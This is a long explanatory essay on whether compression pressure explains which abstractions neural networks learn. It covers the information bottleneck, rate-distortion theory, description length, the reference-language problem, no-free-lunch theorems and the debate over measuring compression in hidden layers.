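# Does compression pressure determine which abstractions neural networks learn?

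## What compression, abstraction and pressure mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights so that the network's outputs on a set of examples score better on a measure called the training objective. As it trains, the network comes to treat some inputs alike and others differently. For example, a network that labels photographs may respond similarly to a spaniel in snow and a spaniel on a sofa, but quite differently to a wolf. An abstraction is a summary like this, which keeps some distinctions among inputs and drops the rest. The words "concept" and "category" refer to abstractions that guide judgement or carry a name.

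Compression is a popular explanation for why a network learns some abstractions and not others. Regular data have shorter descriptions than irregular data, so a learner that finds the regularities can describe its data in fewer bits. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* equates learning with compression, so the more we can compress data, the more we have learned about them. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to large language models. It argues that training is lossy compression, in which the model retains only information relevant to its objective. If something like this is right, compression might explain which concepts a network forms. It might even let people predict whether a system's concepts of harm or honesty will match their own in unfamiliar cases.

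The trouble is that writers in this field use "compression" for several different things, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

### Counting bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify X's value. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits of information one variable provides about the other. It equals H(X) − H(X|Z), the drop in uncertainty about X from learning Z, and is zero when the two are independent.

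Suppose eight equally likely animals differ in three independent yes/no traits (dangerous, edible and large), and each combination of traits belongs to exactly one animal. Identifying the animal takes three yes/no questions, so H(X) is 3 bits. A coarser label Z that records only whether the animal is dangerous uses 1 bit. It keeps 1 bit about danger but 0 bits about edibility, because half of the dangerous animals are edible and so are half of the others. A label that records only edibility also uses 1 bit, but it keeps 1 bit about edibility and 0 bits about danger. Limiting labels to 1 bit therefore doesn't determine which of the two to use. That choice depends on what the label is for, which has to be specified separately.

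Rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of how few bits suffice to describe something within a given level of error, uses a distortion function to assign a penalty to each way of getting the description wrong. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest I(X;Z) that keeps the average penalty at or below D. Suppose the only error that counts is misreporting danger. Perfect reports take 1 bit, and tolerating a wrong report 11% of the time lowers the minimum to half a bit. If misreporting edibility is what counts, the same numbers of bits are needed, but the code records edibility instead. Audio and image formats such as MP3 and JPEG work on this principle, with penalties that reflect what people can hear and see. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) objects that the distortion function determines which features matter, so an arbitrary choice of it is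 "an arbitrary feature selection".

Their remedy, the information bottleneck (IB), replaces the distortion function with a second variable Y, the relevance variable. The best code Z is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The first term counts what the code keeps about the input, and the second counts what it keeps about Y. The number β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for each bit gained about Y. At β = 0 the best code does not distinguish between inputs, and a larger β favours more detail. Whoever sets up the problem has to choose Y, because compression alone cannot determine it. For a recording of speech, Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and the two choices lead to different codes for the same sound.

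With the animals, let Y be danger and β be 2. Lumping all eight together scores 0, grouping by danger scores 1 − 2 = −1, grouping by edibility scores 1 − 0 = 1, and naming every animal scores 3 − 2 = 1. The lowest score is best, so the best code groups by danger. If the relevance variable Y is edibility instead, the same pressure at the same strength favours grouping by edibility. In both cases, the best grouping is what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) describes this as the coarsest grouping that keeps all the relevant information.

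In the example, grouping by danger beats both lumping and naming for every β above 1, and lumping wins for every β below 1, so the best option changes only at β = 1. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that this happens whenever the input determines Y with certainty, which they think is true of most real classification problems. (They attach β to the other term, so their β runs the opposite way.) For β to have a gradual effect, Y has to be a matter of degree. If the animals attacked with eight different probabilities, a higher β would favor finer grades of danger.

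### Describing the data and the rule

Mutual information depends only on probabilities. Other tools measure the length of a description. Grünwald gives the example of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a sequence of 10,000 binary digits that a one-line program can print. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence, so the choice of language hardly matters for long sequences but can matter a great deal for short ones. A more basic obstacle is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input.

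Practical versions use a restricted language and measure the description length, L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D given H. For scattered points, a straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to write out, while a curve through every point leaves no errors but needs as many coefficients as there are points. The description length is usually shortest for a curve between these extremes.

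For a neural network, H is the trained function and D is typically the labels of the training examples. L(H) depends on the code, which the researcher must choose. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that for transformers, the architecture of most language models, the choice of prior over the weights determines their description length and therefore which solutions count as simple. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, compare this choice to choosing a unit of measurement. They also observe that writing out millions of weights naively takes far more bits than writing out the labels.

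Researchers therefore often use an indirect measure, the prequential code. They train a network on a first block of data, count the bits needed to encode the next block's labels given the network's predictions, add that block to the training set and repeat. If a rule is easy to learn, the network predicts well early and the total number of bits is small. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract from this total the bits needed to encode the labels with the finished network, and treat the remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the network itself.

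### Three things called compression

Yang and colleagues complain that some researchers look for compression in the weights and others in the representations, and that it is unclear whether these are the same property. A third, everyday sense of compression is sorting things into a few bins.

The first is discarding information in a layer's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. This is a low I(X;Z). The second is finding a short description of the whole function from inputs to outputs. The third is sorting things into few categories. Four codes for the eight animals pull them apart:

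| Code | Bits kept about the animal | Labels in use | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate name for each animal | 3 | 8 | Short: copy the input |
| Danger only | 1 | 2 | Short: report one trait |
| A fixed but arbitrary split, four and four | 1 | 2 | Usually long: list the members |
| Danger only, with one of four synonyms picked at random each time | 1 | 8 | Short: one trait and a die |

There are 35 ways to split eight animals into two groups of four, and only three of them follow a single trait. Each split keeps exactly 1 bit of information. Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling, so it does not reflect how simple the encoder is, as *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) notes.

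*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives the machine-learning version of the arbitrary split, an encoder that maps each training example to its memorised label. On a balanced yes/no task, the encoder keeps 1 bit, uses two categories and solves the information bottleneck (IB) problem perfectly on the training data. But because it is a lookup table, it has no guarantee of doing better than chance on new examples.

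The random synonyms illustrate a distinction that Strouse and Schwab (2016) draw in *The deterministic information bottleneck* between discarding information about the input and reducing the entropy of the labels. Tishby and colleagues held that label entropy is normally not the quantity to minimise. Strouse and Schwab argue that it often is, for instance when the aim is a small number of clusters.

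Real networks can also classify images without discarding information about them. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier from reversible steps, so that every layer before the last retains all the information in the image. Trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version with 181 million weights got 24.7% of its first guesses wrong, the same as an ordinary network with 26 million. A fully reversible version with 29 million weights had an error of 26.7%, against 25.2% for its closest conventional relative. Hidden layers evidently don't need to discard information for a network to classify well, though keeping it all may make the network slightly less accurate.

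Language models turn out to be reversible, although nobody designs them to be. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for all but a vanishingly small set of weight settings, two different prompts never produce the same internal state at the final position. Ordinary training does not move a model into that set. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same state.

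The theorem is compatible with the argument by Conklin and colleagues that training a language model is lossy compression. It concerns exact values, so two states count as different however close they are. Conklin and colleagues blur each state, by assigning it softly to a set of reference directions, before they measure information. The measured information can therefore fall while the exact states all remain distinct. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes how networks that lose no information still map inputs with the same label into tight clusters. Clustering is probably the more useful notion for studying abstractions, because it concerns the distinctions that later layers can readily use, whereas the theorem also covers distinctions that are very hard to decode.

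The senses are partly connected. Achille and colleagues prove that the information in a network's weights limits a noise-tolerant measure of the information in its activations. The reverse does not hold, so compressed activations are not evidence of a short rule.

### Where the pressure could come from

Compression pressure is anything in the training objective, architecture, optimiser or amount of data that favours solutions needing fewer bits. Engineers add some of it deliberately. For example, the variational information bottleneck, one of the methods that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy survey, adds an explicit penalty on I(X;Z) to the training objective. Having few dimensions, few active units or added noise also limits how much information a layer can carry. Weight decay, used in most training runs, penalises large weights. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) points out that this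 amounts to a bell-curve prior centred on zero. Larger weights take more bits to state under a code built for that prior, so weight decay is a description-length penalty only under that particular code.

Finite data create compression pressure even when nobody intends it. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) score a model by adding the fixed number of bits needed to state it to a number of bits that grows with the number of examples. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better rule takes 600 bits to state and wastes 0.1. The crude rule has the lower total below 1,250 examples, and the better rule has the lower total above that. On this account, the pressure towards simple rules is strongest when data are scarce and weakens as they accumulate.

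The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, also affects what a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, the default choice in much of deep learning, on small networks that had to separate clusters of points. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible. Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions or features, therefore depends partly on how people train them, and results from gradient descent may not carry over to Adam. Most training also estimates each update from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that this small-batch noise restores the simplicity bias of Muon, a newer optimiser.

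Some of the bias may exist before training. *Deep lifts* (2026) reviews evidence that weights drawn uniformly at random produce some functions much more often than others, and that this unevenness accounts for a good part of the bias seen after training. It also cites cases where gradient methods beat random sampling, which architecture alone cannot explain.

These sources need not all favor the same kind of simplicity. Small weights, straight boundaries and short programs are different properties, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) identifies "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" in the literature. An experiment that finds a bias towards one does not establish a bias towards the others.

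### Three claims inside one question

Whether compression pressure determine​s which abstractions networks learn is really a matter of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The pressure exists: something in ordinary training favours solutions that need fewer bits, in a sense that the researcher has specified.
2. The pressure selects the abstractions. With the data and the task held fixed, changing the pressure changes which distinctions the network keeps, and in the direction that the compression account predicts.
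3. The pressure selects the abstractions that humans use, including in new and extreme cases.

People often cite evidence for one claim as support for the next. For example, a learner might be able to store only 1 bit per animal and sort animals by danger. The 1-bit limit establishes the first claim but not the second, since the learner may sort by danger only because its training rewarded answers about danger. Establishing the third claim requires comparing the learner with people on animals outside the original eight, such as a tame wolf. Studies of colour words suggest that human categories can also be efficient codes, but for what people need to communicate. A network trained for other tasks could compress just as well and learn categories that no human language has a word for.

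## What the mathematics of compression proves and what it leaves open

Once someone has chosen a relevance variable Y, the information bottleneck (IB) singles out particular categories. Tishby and colleagues proved that the best code satisfies three equations at once:

p(z|x) = p(z) · 2^(−β·D(x,z)) / N(x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(z|x) p(x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

Here x is an input, z is a category and y is a value of Y. The first equation gives the probability that the code puts x into z, which is higher when z is common and lower when z fits x badly. N(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. The second equation gives the frequency of each category. The third gives the category's forecast of Y, which is the average of its members' forecasts, weighted by each member's share of the category.

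The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(x,z) = Σ p(y|x) log₂[p(y|x)/p(y|z)], summed over the values of Y. It is the average number of extra bits needed to record Y for input x with a code designed for the whole category z. Two inputs that look nothing alike can share a category without adding any extra bits if they give the same probabilities for Y. In rate-distortion theory the researcher has to choose such a measure, but Tishby and colleagues derived this one from the IB trade-off.

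Suppose a forager eats four equally common kinds of berry, which cause illness 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the time, and let Y be whether illness follows. The calculation starts with two equally common categories, with forecast illness rates of 80% and 20%. For the riskiest berry, D is 0.05 bits in the first category and 1.65 bits in the second. At β = 5, this difference of 1.6 bits gives odds of 2⁸, or 256 to 1, in favour of the first category. For the 70% berry the odds are only 16 to 1. Because some berries still land in the less likely category, the two forecasts shift to about 79% and 21%, which changes D and therefore the odds. Tishby and colleagues solve the equations by repeating this cycle until nothing changes. They proved that the cycle converges, but not that it reaches the same code from every starting point.

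### How categories split as β rises

At low β, the best code for the berries is a single category. As β rises, nothing happens until a critical value, where the category begins to split. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) gives the condition: a category z can split only where 1/β is an eigenvalue of a matrix with the entries

C(x,x′) = Σ p(y|x) p(y|x′) p(x′|z) / p(y|z),

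summed over the values of Y. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches some direction without turning it. When Y has just two values, the condition reduces to β = r(1 − r)/v, where r is the category's average risk of illness and v is the variance of that risk among its members.

For all four berries together, r is 0.5 and v is 0.10, so the first split comes at β = 2.5. Below that value, the forager does best to ignore the kind of berry, because each bit about the kind of berry gives at most 0.4 bits about illness. As β rises above 2.5, the code separates the two risky berries from the two safer ones, loosely at first and then almost perfectly. The risks differ much less within each pair, so v is only 0.01 and the pairs don't split until β is around 16. So as β increases, the code's abstractions go from one category to two, then four. If every berry were either always harmful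 or always harmless, v would equal r(1 − r) and the only transition would be at β = 1, as with the eight animals.

No one specifies in advance how many categories the code uses at each stage or where the boundaries fall. This is the strongest formal support for the idea that compression pressure selects abstractions. But the series also depends on Y, as in the animal example, and on how often each kind of berry comes up. If the 90% and 10% berries each make up only 5% of the forager's diet, and the other two kinds 45% each, the first split moves from β = 2.5 to about 4.8. At β = 3, the forager should therefore distinguish risky berries from safer ones under the original frequencies but not under the new ones, even though each kind of berry is just as dangerous in both cases.

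When X and Y are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped, with linear relations between them), the critical values have an exact formula, which *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) gives as β = 1/(1 − λ). Each λ is roughly the share of the variation in one direction of the data that remains after Y is known. A direction with λ = 0.2 enters the code at β = 1.25, and one with λ = 0.9 at β = 10. As β rises, the code therefore gains dimensions one at a time, starting with the most informative about Y.

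Networks trained with an explicit IB objective show similar jumps. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derived a condition for these transitions and showed that they correspond to when a network starts learning new classes. Their theory predicted when a network would start learning new classes of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, and which digits were harder. It also predicted the most prominent transitions on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In these experiments, compression affected when the network told two digits apart, but the network sorted images by digit because people had labeled them that way.

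### Does keeping fewer bits reduce error?

A second group of theorems concerns generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on examples outside its training set. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training set. If compressing the input always reduced this gap, we would have reason to expect successful networks to compress.

An earlier conjecture put the gap at roughly the square root of 2^I(X;Z)/2n, where n is the number of training examples. With 20 bits in the code and 50,000 examples this comes to about 3, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a much better bound for an encoder chosen independently of the training data. The gap then shrinks roughly as

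√[(I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n].

The number of bits now appears directly rather than as an exponent, so 20 bits and 50,000 examples give a bound of about 0.02, before constants. The bound also counts only I(X;Z|Y), the information Z keeps about the input that is irrelevant to the label. A code can reduce this to zero without losing information about Y, whereas reducing I(X;Z) to zero would remove that information too.

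In ordinary training, though, the network learns its encoder from the same examples it uses to learn the labels. For this case, Kawaguchi and colleagues replace I(X;Z|Y) with I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S), where φ is the encoder and S is the training set. The new term is the number of bits the encoder carries about its training examples.

The bound has to include this term because an encoder can produce short codes just by moving all the complexity into itself, as the table of memorised labels from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues does. With n unpredictable yes/no labels, the table holds at least n bits about the training set. Dividing by n gives at least 1 however large the training set is, so the bound guarantees nothing about new examples. An encoder that applies one simple rule to every input needs to hold far less information about the training set, and its bound falls as n grows.

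Limiting I(X;Z) is therefore one way to control error, but Kawaguchi and colleagues state that it isn't necessary. Their theorem takes the lowest bound across layers. At the output layer, the term for information about the input disappears, leaving only the term for information the network has absorbed from its training set. So a network could keep every detail of its inputs in every hidden layer and still have a good guarantee if the rule it learned depended little on the particular training examples. In their experiments, the amount of superfluous information in the hidden layers often correlated with the generalisation gap, which is compatible with error being controlled in either way.

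These bounds have practical limits. Their simple square-root form applies as n becomes large, and the main theorems assume finitely many possible inputs, partly because mutual information can be infinite in deterministic networks with continuous inputs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also constructed inputs with an entropy of only 2 bits for which learning to within 1% error could take as many as 2¹⁰⁰ examples. One input accounts for 99% of cases, which keeps the entropy low, but the other 1% are spread over an enormous number of rare inputs that the learner has to see one by one.

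The more serious problem in determining which abstractions a network learns is that a bound doesn't single out one code. Many groupings can keep the same number of irrelevant bits, use equally simple encoders, and so get the same guarantee. The guarantee also covers only new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Two concepts that agree on nearly all ordinary cases can have almost the same error on that distribution but disagree completely about the extreme cases where people most want to know what a system will do.

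### The reference language

Description length seems to offer a way to break such ties, by favoring the concept with the shortest program among those that fit the data. Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise, but only relative to a reference language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) lists Python, Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft among the systems that can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and any of them could serve as the basis for a reference language.

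The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is short. Write an interpreter for B in language A. Any program in B now also runs in A, with the interpreter attached to the front, so the complexity of x in A is at most its complexity in B plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The interpreter doesn't depend on x, which is why one constant covers every object. (The full proof, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, also deals with marking where the interpreter ends and the program begins.)

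Andrei Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that the constant c would be "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands" for reasonable languages, as quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff. He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes unique. That seems right for a novel that takes millions of bits to store. But a concept may take only a few hundred bits, and then c can be as large as the concept's complexity.

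Suppose there are two candidate concepts of a poisonous berry, one based on its toxins and one on its colour and size. The interpreters between languages A and B are 250 bits long, and the shortest programs have these lengths:

| Concept | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins | 300 | 500 |
| Colour and size | 420 | 220 |

No entry changes by more than 250 bits between the two languages, so the theorem holds. But the toxin concept is 120 bits shorter than the colour concept in A and 280 bits longer in B. Switching languages can lengthen one concept by up to 250 bits and shorten the other by the same amount, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking only when the gap is more than 500 bits.

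More data can overcome the constant, but only if it includes enough berries that the two concepts sort differently. Suppose the toxin concept is correct and the colour concept needs 1 extra bit for each of these berries. After 280 of them, the total description lengths in language B are equal, and after that the toxin concept has the shorter total. Berries that both concepts sort alike add the same amount to both totals, so even a million of them would leave the difference unchanged. The choice of language therefore matters most for concepts that agree on all the training data but sort later cases differently.

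The theorem allows contrived languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes adding a very short command to an ordinary universal machine that makes it print one chosen string. The string then looks simple because the machine already contains it. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations of Algorithmic Complexity* (2016) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large for this sort of reason.

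It is hard to rule out such a language as unnatural without appealing to the concepts we already find natural. Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction from 1954 is the classic example. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green", but in a language that has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention a date. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of reference machine one of the outstanding problems of the field. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and suggests that it is easier to argue for the naturalness of an encoding than of a machine. That may help, but the argument would still have to come from outside the theory.

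### No free lunch, and the reply from real data

If no language is privileged, perhaps no preference for simple concepts is justified. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to support this. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts, on three successive mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ possible prediction rules. Every rule is right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three histories, and never in one. Averaged over the eight histories, a rule that predicts patterns will continue does no better than one that predicts they will break.

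The crucial step is giving all histories equal weight. Critics replied that this amounts to assuming a world in which the past carries no information about the future, so unsurprisingly no method learns anything. Wolpert answered that anyone who favours a particular algorithm has to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who gave no good reason for the equal weights, and it is hard to see what such a reason could be. They accept a weaker conclusion that doesn't need the weights. Any rule that predicts from data alone does badly in some situations where another rule does well. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some conclusions to others that fit the data equally well.

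A preference for compressible patterns is one such bias. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simpler problems (those with lower Kolmogorov complexity) are more probable, some algorithms do better than others on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that simpler problems are in fact more common in the real world and that neural networks are suited to them.

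Goldblum and colleagues start from the fact that almost all possible datasets are incompressible. At most 1 in 512 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. They prove that if labels are uniformly random, then with high probability no classifier much smaller than the dataset can predict them appreciably better than guessing. They also trained networks on real image and tabular datasets, compressed the networks, and used them to encode the labels. On most of the datasets, the encoded labels and the compressed network together were far shorter than a plain list of the labels. The savings are large enough to show that these labels aren't random, whichever reasonable language is used to write the programs.

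Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether networks are biased toward simple patterns even on data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on the resulting pictures. The networks did well even though the pictures have none of the spatial structure that such networks use in photographs. A bound on test error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the actual error.

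They also measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, and the largest version of the model was more strongly biased toward simple sequences than much smaller versions were. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose weights were random, produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

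This is good evidence that a pressure towards simplicity exists, and a convincing answer to the claim that all learners are equally good. It is weaker evidence about which description language the networks' bias towards simplicity corresponds to. For the GPT-3 test, Goldblum and colleagues counted a sequence as simple if it had a short formula built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence. For the random GPT-2 models, they counted a sequence as simple if it repeated a short unit. Both measures are sensible, but each is a small language that the researchers chose, and a sequence that is simple in neither might have a short program in Python. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers cannot implement many short algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation per input.

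Not all architectures share this bias towards simplicity. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces it to particular components, including ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs), residual connections and layer normalisation, and reports that other designs can favour any chosen level of complexity. So the architecture seems to play much of the role that the reference language plays in the theory. Engineers settled on these components largely because they worked well on real data, which may be why the bias matches real data as well as it does.

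Even a perfect match would not determine which simple concept a network learns. The same photographs may have compressible labels for species, colour, and indoor or outdoor setting. A bias towards low complexity can explain why a network learns any of these more easily than random labels, but not why it would use one rather than another when the training task allows both.

### What the theory takes as given

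The formal results depend on three inputs that compression doesn't provide:

- a relevance variable or distortion measure, which determines what counts as a loss
- a reference language, which determines what counts as short
- a data distribution, which determines how often each case comes up and so how much each distinction is worth.

In ordinary training, all three have identifiable sources. For an image classifier, people supply the labels and collect the photographs, and the architecture and optimiser together serve as the language. For a language model, the relevance variable is the next piece of text. This is a much richer target than a set of labels, since predicting what people write requires many of the distinctions that people make. If the model ends up with human-like concepts, a good part of the reason may be that people produced both its target and its data. Compression would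 explain how the model stores those distinctions compactly, and perhaps which ones it drops first when capacity is limited.

The claim that compression alone determines a network's concepts is therefore mathematically false. But for a given target, architecture and dataset, the pressure to compress can still favour one grouping over another. Some theorists hope to weaken these conditions, for example with natural latents, which are summaries that different learners of the same data would supposedly share whatever their task. Even with all three conditions fixed, a theorem about the best code doesn't establish that gradient descent finds it. Checking whether it does requires examining what trained networks discard.

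## Measurements of what hidden layers discard

Naftali Tishby, one of the inventors of the information bottleneck, thought that gradient descent finds nearly optimal codes and that researchers could watch it happen. In 2015, he and Noga Zaslavsky proposed treating each hidden layer of a network as a code Z for the input X, and plotting the information Z keeps about the input, I(X;Z), against the information it keeps about the label Y, I(Z;Y). Each layer is a point on this plot, called the information plane, and the point moves as the network trains.

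*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked these points in a small network. The network took in 12 binary digits, which represented 12 positions on a sphere, and had to give a yes/no label that stayed the same when the sphere was rotated. Identifying one of the 4,096 possible inputs takes 12 bits, but rotation sorts them into only 64 groups, so an efficient layer needs at most 6 bits.

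The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into for each of the 4,096 inputs. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different starting weights and training samples.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of epochs after that, they lost information about the input and ended up close to the theoretical curve of best codes. The training objective did not require this compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed the compression phase was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

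They attributed the compression to the noise in small-batch training. After about 350 epochs, the average weight update became much smaller than the random variation between batches. From then on, they argued, the weights mostly wander at random among settings that keep the training error low, which maximises the uncertainty about the input that remains once a layer's state is known or, equivalently, minimises I(X;Z). If they were right, ordinary training would contain a compression pressure that nobody had deliberately added, and this pressure would explain why networks generalise.

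However, when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed a lot of information about the label, which they compared to overfitting. So compression accompanied good generalisation only when the network had enough data to learn what was irrelevant.

They saw the same two phases on a second artificial task. On MNIST, they measured only the weight updates, which also went from steady to noisy, and inferred that compression would follow.

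### Why the exact information cannot fall

The exact value of I(X;Z) could hardly have fallen in these networks. Suppose a single unit has output h = tanh(wX), where X can be any real number and w isn't zero. The tanh curve never levels off completely, so every input gives a different output. Each additional binary digit of h narrows down X by about half, which adds 1 bit of information about X. The network's mathematics doesn't limit the number of digits in h, so h carries infinitely many bits about X.

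The formula I(X;h) = H(h) − H(h|X) gives the same answer. For continuous variables, these entropies can be negative. Once X is known, h has no spread, so H(h|X) is minus infinity, and subtracting it makes the mutual information infinite.

If the inputs come from a finite list, the information is finite but constant. With 4,096 equally likely inputs that all give different outputs, it is 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this holds for activation functions such as tanh at all but a vanishingly small set of weight settings. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem about prompts is a similar result for language models.

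Binning makes the measured mutual information change. Let T be the bin that h falls into. The input determines T, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), which measures how widely the outputs are spread over the bins.

An example from Goldfeld and colleagues shows what this does. They trained one tanh neuron on four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where the first three share a label. The neuron learned an output of about tanh(w(x − 2.3)), with w growing from zero during training. Sorting these outputs into 30 equal bins gives:

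| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Bins in use | Binned information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | −0.49, −0.32, −0.13, 0.07 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | −0.99995, −0.997, −0.86, 0.60 | 3 | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | Three within 0.00001 of −1, and 0.998 | 2 | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |

The binned information rises and then falls, as in the two-phase theory, although only the size of one weight, w, changes. The exact information stays at 2 bits once w is nonzero.

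The neuron does, however, end up giving almost the same output for three inputs with the same label, far from its output for the fourth. Binning the outputs makes this look like lost information because the bins are much wider than the remaining differences. It is fair to call this a loss if later layers can't use differences of 0.00001, but binning can't show whether they can, because the bins are part of the measurement and not the network.

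### Changing the activation function, the bins and the noise

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested each part of the two-phase theory separately in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. Using the original code, they reproduced the compression phase with tanh. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which leaves positive inputs of any size unchanged, and divided the whole range of activity during training into 100 bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

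They got the same contrast on MNIST with a larger network and a different estimator. They also tried softsign, which levels off at both ends but more gently than tanh, and found modest compression. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave none. We would expect this from the one-neuron example. As weights grow, tanh pushes outputs into the bins at the two ends, while ReLU spreads the positive ones further apart.

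Even with tanh, changing the bins removed the compression in most layers. Saxe and colleagues kept the network and training the same but made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, where the curve is flat, so that each bin covered an equal range of the unit's input instead of its output. When they used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest layers near the output lost information, at the very end of training.

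The measured information in a hidden layer can also differ between networks that behave identically. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Halving the first weight and doubling the second leaves every output unchanged. But these calculations often assume a small, fixed amount of noise in the hidden value between the two weights, and under that assumption the change lowers the measured information by about 1 bit. The two networks generalise equally well, so this difference can't have anything to do with generalisation.

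Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposed cause of compression, the randomness of small-batch updates. When they removed this randomness by training on the full dataset at every step, tanh networks compressed just as much. ReLU networks went through the same change from steady to noisy updates without compressing. The original argument also has a gap, because random updates make the weights hard to predict from one training run to the next, but it doesn't follow that the layers of any one trained network carry less information about their input.

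Linear networks (which have no activation function) trained to imitate another linear network did not compress, whether they generalised well or overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed substantially but overfitted modestly. All four combinations of compression and generalisation therefore occur, which is hard to reconcile with one being the main cause of the other.

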